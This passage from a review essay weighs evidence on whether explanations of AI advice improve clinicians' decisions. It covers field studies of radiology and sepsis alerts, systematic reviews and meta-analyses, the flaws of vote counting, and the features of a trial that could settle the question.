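*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools in their daily work, with the workload and consequences that interviews about mock-ups leave out. One department looked for breast cancer, another for lung cancer, and a third estimated children's bone age from X-rays. The tools' results often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without any explanation, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain.

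Radiologists in all three departments had AI tools, but only those in the lung department regularly used the results. They took the time to work out how a result might relate to what they had seen, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this or use the results in their final judgments.

The lung radiologists were in effect constructing the explanation that the tool lacked. This required them to return to the images, which gave them an advantage over someone who reads a finished rationale. But they could also talk themselves into accepting a wrong result by finding a faint shadow that seemed to justify it. The study describes how radiologists worked and does not measure whether the lung department's diagnoses became more accurate, so it can't show whether returning to the images helped them more often than it misled them.

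### Sepsis alerts and the people around them

*"The Human Body is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes a sepsis program that Duke University Hospital began using without an explanation for each patient's score. Nurses on a rapid response team watched the scores and phoned emergency doctors about patients at high risk. To earn trust, the developers instead defined the problem with the staff, built relationships with the people who would use the program, left decisions to the professionals and kept collecting their comments after the launch.

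This counts against the claim that clinicians will not use a system unless it explains each output. But they may still have received explanations from colleagues. A doctor who gets a call about a high score is likely to ask why, and a nurse who has looked through the record can offer a clinical reason, though that reason may be unrelated to how the model calculated the score. The account also comes from the team that developed the program, which had an interest in presenting its introduction as a success.

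Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* after interviewing clinicians who used a different sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. The clinicians saw the system as a partner rather than a substitute for their judgment. They could come to trust it without understanding much about machine learning, through their own experience with it, experts' endorsement, evidence that it worked, and a design that left them in charge.

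*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed patients at five hospitals that used this alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill they were. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise or treat, so the alert may account for only part of the difference. All of these patients had sepsis, so the comparison includes only correct alerts. It suggests that acting quickly on a correct alert is good for patients, but it can't show how well clinicians dismissed false ones.

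*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, compared clinicians with and without a language model tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. The tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers came from the clinics' operator and from OpenAI, which supplied the model. They say that these results required active efforts to get staff to use the tool.

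The study's results are encouraging for the tool as a whole. But no group received the warnings without the accompanying text, so it is unclear how much the reasons in that text contributed. The warnings alone might have prompted many of the same clinicians to recheck their notes.

### Whether explanations matter less with familiarity

Rahman and colleagues conclude from their Australian interviews that explanations are critical for establishing trust in a new system and become less important as clinicians get to know it. This is plausible, because a doctor who has seen a program perform well for a year can rely on its record, just as she relies on a colleague whose judgment has proved sound.

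But none of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven tool for clinical decisions. Each gave one interview about a prototype, so the researchers did not observe trust changing over time. The researchers drew partly on an existing theory that people first trust an algorithm because they expect it to be useful, and later because they have found it useful. The 11 participants who said that repeated exposure and consistent performance would build their trust were predicting their own reactions.

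The field studies support half of the conclusion. Henry and colleagues' clinicians had used a system and named experience with it as a source of trust. But the hospital at Duke introduced its program without case-level explanations, so these can't be indispensable at the start. Validation and respected colleagues can apparently establish trust too. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* concludes that successful deployment depends less on how the explanation is designed than on users' initial attitudes and clinical performance as experts judge it.

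Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues said it comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, as it does with laboratory results. Two of the Australian interviewees wanted respected clinicians to endorse a system first. The laboratory comparison is a good one, but laboratories keep earning that trust by regularly running samples whose correct result they already know. Certification before launch would not show that a program had later become less accurate as the hospital's patients or equipment changed.

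Clinicians also learn less from experience with a program than it might seem. If a program is right 80% of the time and a nurse finds out whether 40 of its alerts were correct, her estimate of its accuracy could fall anywhere from about 68% to 92% by chance. Only about eight of those alerts will have been wrong, which is too few to learn what the program's explanations look like when it is mistaken. Often she will not find out whether an alert was correct, because if staff treat the patient and he does not deteriorate, either the alert was false or the treatment worked.

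An HIV clinician in Wu and colleagues' study distrusted AI but was willing to use the program alongside normal practice and see whether it helped. That would be a better way to gain experience, because if staff recorded their own judgment first, a hospital could later tell them whether they or the program had been right. They would then learn from the program's errors as well as from the cases in which it agreed with them.

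If experienced users need explanations less, the people who read them will mostly be new or junior staff. Some of the Australian interviewees thought that juniors needed explanations most, because they are still learning. Juniors may also rely on the AI more, as the medical students did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Hospitals could test the claim about familiarity using records that their software can easily keep. These would show how often each clinician opens an explanation in the first week and again after six months, and whether, after reading one, she accepts right and wrong advice at different rates. If clinicians read fewer explanations over time, they may have learned when the program is reliable, or they may have stopped checking. This difference would matter when the developer updated the model, because clinicians who had stopped reading the explanations would be unlikely to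 notice that the reasons had changed.

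## What the systematic reviews find and how strong the evidence is

Researchers have rarely studied explanations in routine care. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI support. Only two were done in real clinical settings, and only one followed decisions over time. Reviews therefore draw mostly on short experiments and questionnaires. The reviews reach different conclusions about explanations, largely because they include different studies and make different comparisons.

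### Counts from medical imaging

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI results for medical images. For each outcome, they counted how many studies explicitly measured it and how many reported a favourable effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
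| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Explanations did best when clinicians were asked whether they found them useful, and worst when clinicians had to resist wrong advice, which only six studies tested. In one of those six, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified.

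Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however good its methods were, and the median study had ten. The rating therefore combines bias, which shifts results in one direction, with small sample size, which makes them less precise.

Not all eight studies with a low risk of bias tested decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, and others measured satisfaction or comprehension. The review reports diagnostic results for only three. In Jin and Fatehi's study, heatmaps did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy. More detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate in diagnosing breast cancer. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who saw AI predictions with heatmaps during routine work did not change their diagnoses. The best studies in the review therefore don't support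 its count of 23 favourable results out of 34.

### Why such counts mislead

Counting favourable studies, known as vote counting, gives every study equal weight regardless of its size, quality or effect size. An experiment with four clinicians counts as much as one with 118. Vote counting can also hide a real benefit. If explanations helped, but each study was so small that it had only a 30% chance of detecting the benefit, about 70% of the studies would show no significant effect.

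The choice of comparison causes a more serious problem. Ud Din and colleagues accept either AI without an explanation or no AI at all as the baseline for diagnostic decisions. When the baseline is no AI, the measured gain has two parts:

gain over no AI = gain from the prediction + further gain from the explanation.

The review lists the neurosurgeons' 6-point rise in accuracy among its favourable results, but 5.2 of those points came from the prediction rather than the heatmap. Comparing explained AI advice with no AI can also make a harmful explanation look helpful. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study did better when the AI gave a written explanation with its answer than when they had no AI, but they scored 8.1 points higher still when it gave the answer alone.

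Predictions often help without any explanation. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies and 67,700 evaluations, found that clinicians at every level of training diagnosed better with AI. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people given no AI, predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. Without the group that saw predictions alone, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

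Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reported favourable findings in 121 of 140 studies, though "favourable" could mean greater accuracy, faster work or better acceptance by users. They warn against reading the figure as an estimate of effectiveness. Most of the studies that made a direct comparison compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Jackson and colleagues instead examined the effect of adding explanations to AI advice. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

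| Review | Comparison | Favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | AI against no AI | 76 of 87 (87%) |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Explained AI against either no AI or unexplained AI | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Jackson and colleagues | Explained AI against unexplained AI | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Reviews whose comparisons isolate the explanation more closely find a smaller share of favourable results. The reviews also differ in other ways, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole gap. For example, Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would have removed most of the imaging studies.

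### Estimates of the explanation's own effect

A meta-analysis avoids some of the faults of vote counting because it combines effect sizes and gives more weight to precise results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found no effect of explanations on performance compared with predictions alone. A larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found a small additional gain. The gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

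Neither meta-analysis is limited to medicine, and clinicians may respond differently from other people. Also, as in the 100-case example at the start, an average gain in performance doesn't show that people recognised errors.

The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of explanation, whereas Ud Din and colleagues concluded that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The largest supporting study had 118 participants, whom the review describes as non-experts. Compared with two kinds of heatmap, they preferred altered images that would have changed the AI's answer, and reported more trust and satisfaction with them. Two smaller studies, with 10 and 16 readers, are more relevant to the question. In one, clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the other, they saw similar past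 cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs make clinicians compare alternatives, which is a plausible way to expose errors, but the samples are too small to establish that it works.

### Trust and experience

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and could increase or decrease it in two. Two others found no effect, and one was inconclusive. None of the ten had a low risk of bias.

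These studies may not have measured the same thing. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, examined 40 studies of trust and found that only 15 defined it, each differently. In Strong and colleagues' review, 57 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used clinicians' own reports, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's competence.

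The first melanoma study shows that a trust score can reveal little. Chanda and colleagues found that trust rose by about 17.5% when the system added explanations, although accuracy hardly changed. Trust depended heavily on whether clinicians agreed with the system, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. But it was almost identical whether the system displayed high certainty (6.95) or low certainty (6.96), even though the certainty display was meant to warn clinicians about doubtful advice.

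One study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review covered acceptance as well as trust. In it, 41 doctors and pharmacists considered chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

Other studies are more encouraging. In two that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a useful explanation should. But in three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Strong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved a combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is favourable evidence, although such a score can also rise simply because clinicians accept more recommendations.

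Jackson and colleagues also found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less. In four of five studies, experts reported less trust or found the AI less helpful. In five of ten studies, they followed its advice less often, and the other five showed no clear relationship. Since experts usually have less to gain from advice, Jackson and colleagues suggest that trust may be about right for each group. But individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

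A simple calculation shows why both can be true. Suppose a program is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, a specialist about 90% and a trainee about 65%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the specialist disagrees with the program 26 times, and the program is right in 8 of those. The trainee disagrees 41 times, and the program is right in 28. When they disagree with the program, the specialist should therefore usually keep her own answer and the trainee should usually switch. But a specialist who always keeps her answer gains nothing from the program. To benefit, she has to recognise some of the 8 cases in which it is right, and she cannot do that from her general level of trust in it.

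### How inclusion rules change the evidence

Reviews also differ on whether to include experiments with simulated AI systems. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies and excluded any that used simulated systems or explanations written by people. They reasoned that real models and explanation methods have limitations that a designer must take into account. Jackson and colleagues included simulated systems, which supplied the advice in 12 of their 45 studies.

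When researchers invent a system for an experiment, they can control exactly when its advice is wrong. But they also decide whether wrong advice comes with a convincing explanation, so they cannot learn how often that happens in a real product. Experiments with real systems can show this but may contain too few errors to study. Research on general users has the same problem. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* notes that only four of the earlier comparisons it cites among general users had both real models and real explanation methods.

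These rules can exclude important results. Ud Din and colleagues left out an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions because its explanations were designed by hand. That experiment found that heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues' review also lacks Jabbour and colleagues' trial, and none of the studies it includes had more than 118 clinicians. Jackson and colleagues do include the trial, among the studies that found no effect.

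Despite these differences, the reviews by Ud Din, Jackson, Rosenbacke, Strong and their colleagues agree that greater trust is not a good in itself, and that explanations have mixed effects and can encourage clinicians to accept wrong advice. They disagree mostly about how often explanations help, the question vote counts are least able to answer.

### A trial that would answer the question

To find out whether explanations help clinicians judge recommendations, a trial needs six features:

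- One group sees the prediction alone and another sees the same prediction with an explanation.
- The advice is right and wrong in realistic proportions, because clinicians who meet constant errors may become unusually suspicious.
- The researchers report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.
- The explanations are faithful to a real model. Otherwise, the trial tests only how persuasive they are.
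- The participants are practising clinicians doing work they know.
- There is enough wrong advice to detect a useful difference.

Studies should also randomize who sees the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, sonographers saw it only in the last of three stages. Their confidence rose, but some of them may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

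The last item on the list is the most demanding. Suppose that clinicians accept 50% of wrong advice without an explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings of wrong advice needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 384.

If 20% of the advice is wrong, each group needs about 1,920 readings, or 96 clinicians who each read 20 cases. Each group needs more clinicians than this because decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between a clinician's four responses to wrong advice, each group needs about 125 clinicians.

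The next table shows how nine trials compare with this design. It omits the fifth feature, recruiting clinicians, because all nine trials did so. There is no agreed figure for a realistic mix of right and wrong advice, so any mix in which between two thirds and nine tenths of the advice was right counts as realistic here. "Partly" in the column on separate results mostly means that researchers reported accuracy or scores for right and wrong advice instead of acceptance.

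| Trial | Prediction alone as comparison | Realistic mix | Separate results | Faithful explanation | Enough wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Xu and colleagues (physicians) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
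| Prinster and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Festor and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |

No trial has all of these features. The first melanoma study comes closest, but all of its participants saw the explanations last. Jabbour and colleagues assigned heatmaps at random and had enough participants to detect a 10-point difference, but half of their AI advice came from a deliberately biased model. Neither trial showed that explanations clearly helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

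The treatment trials fall further short. A larger sample alone would not fix them, because researchers would still need a defensible way to decide which recommendations were wrong.
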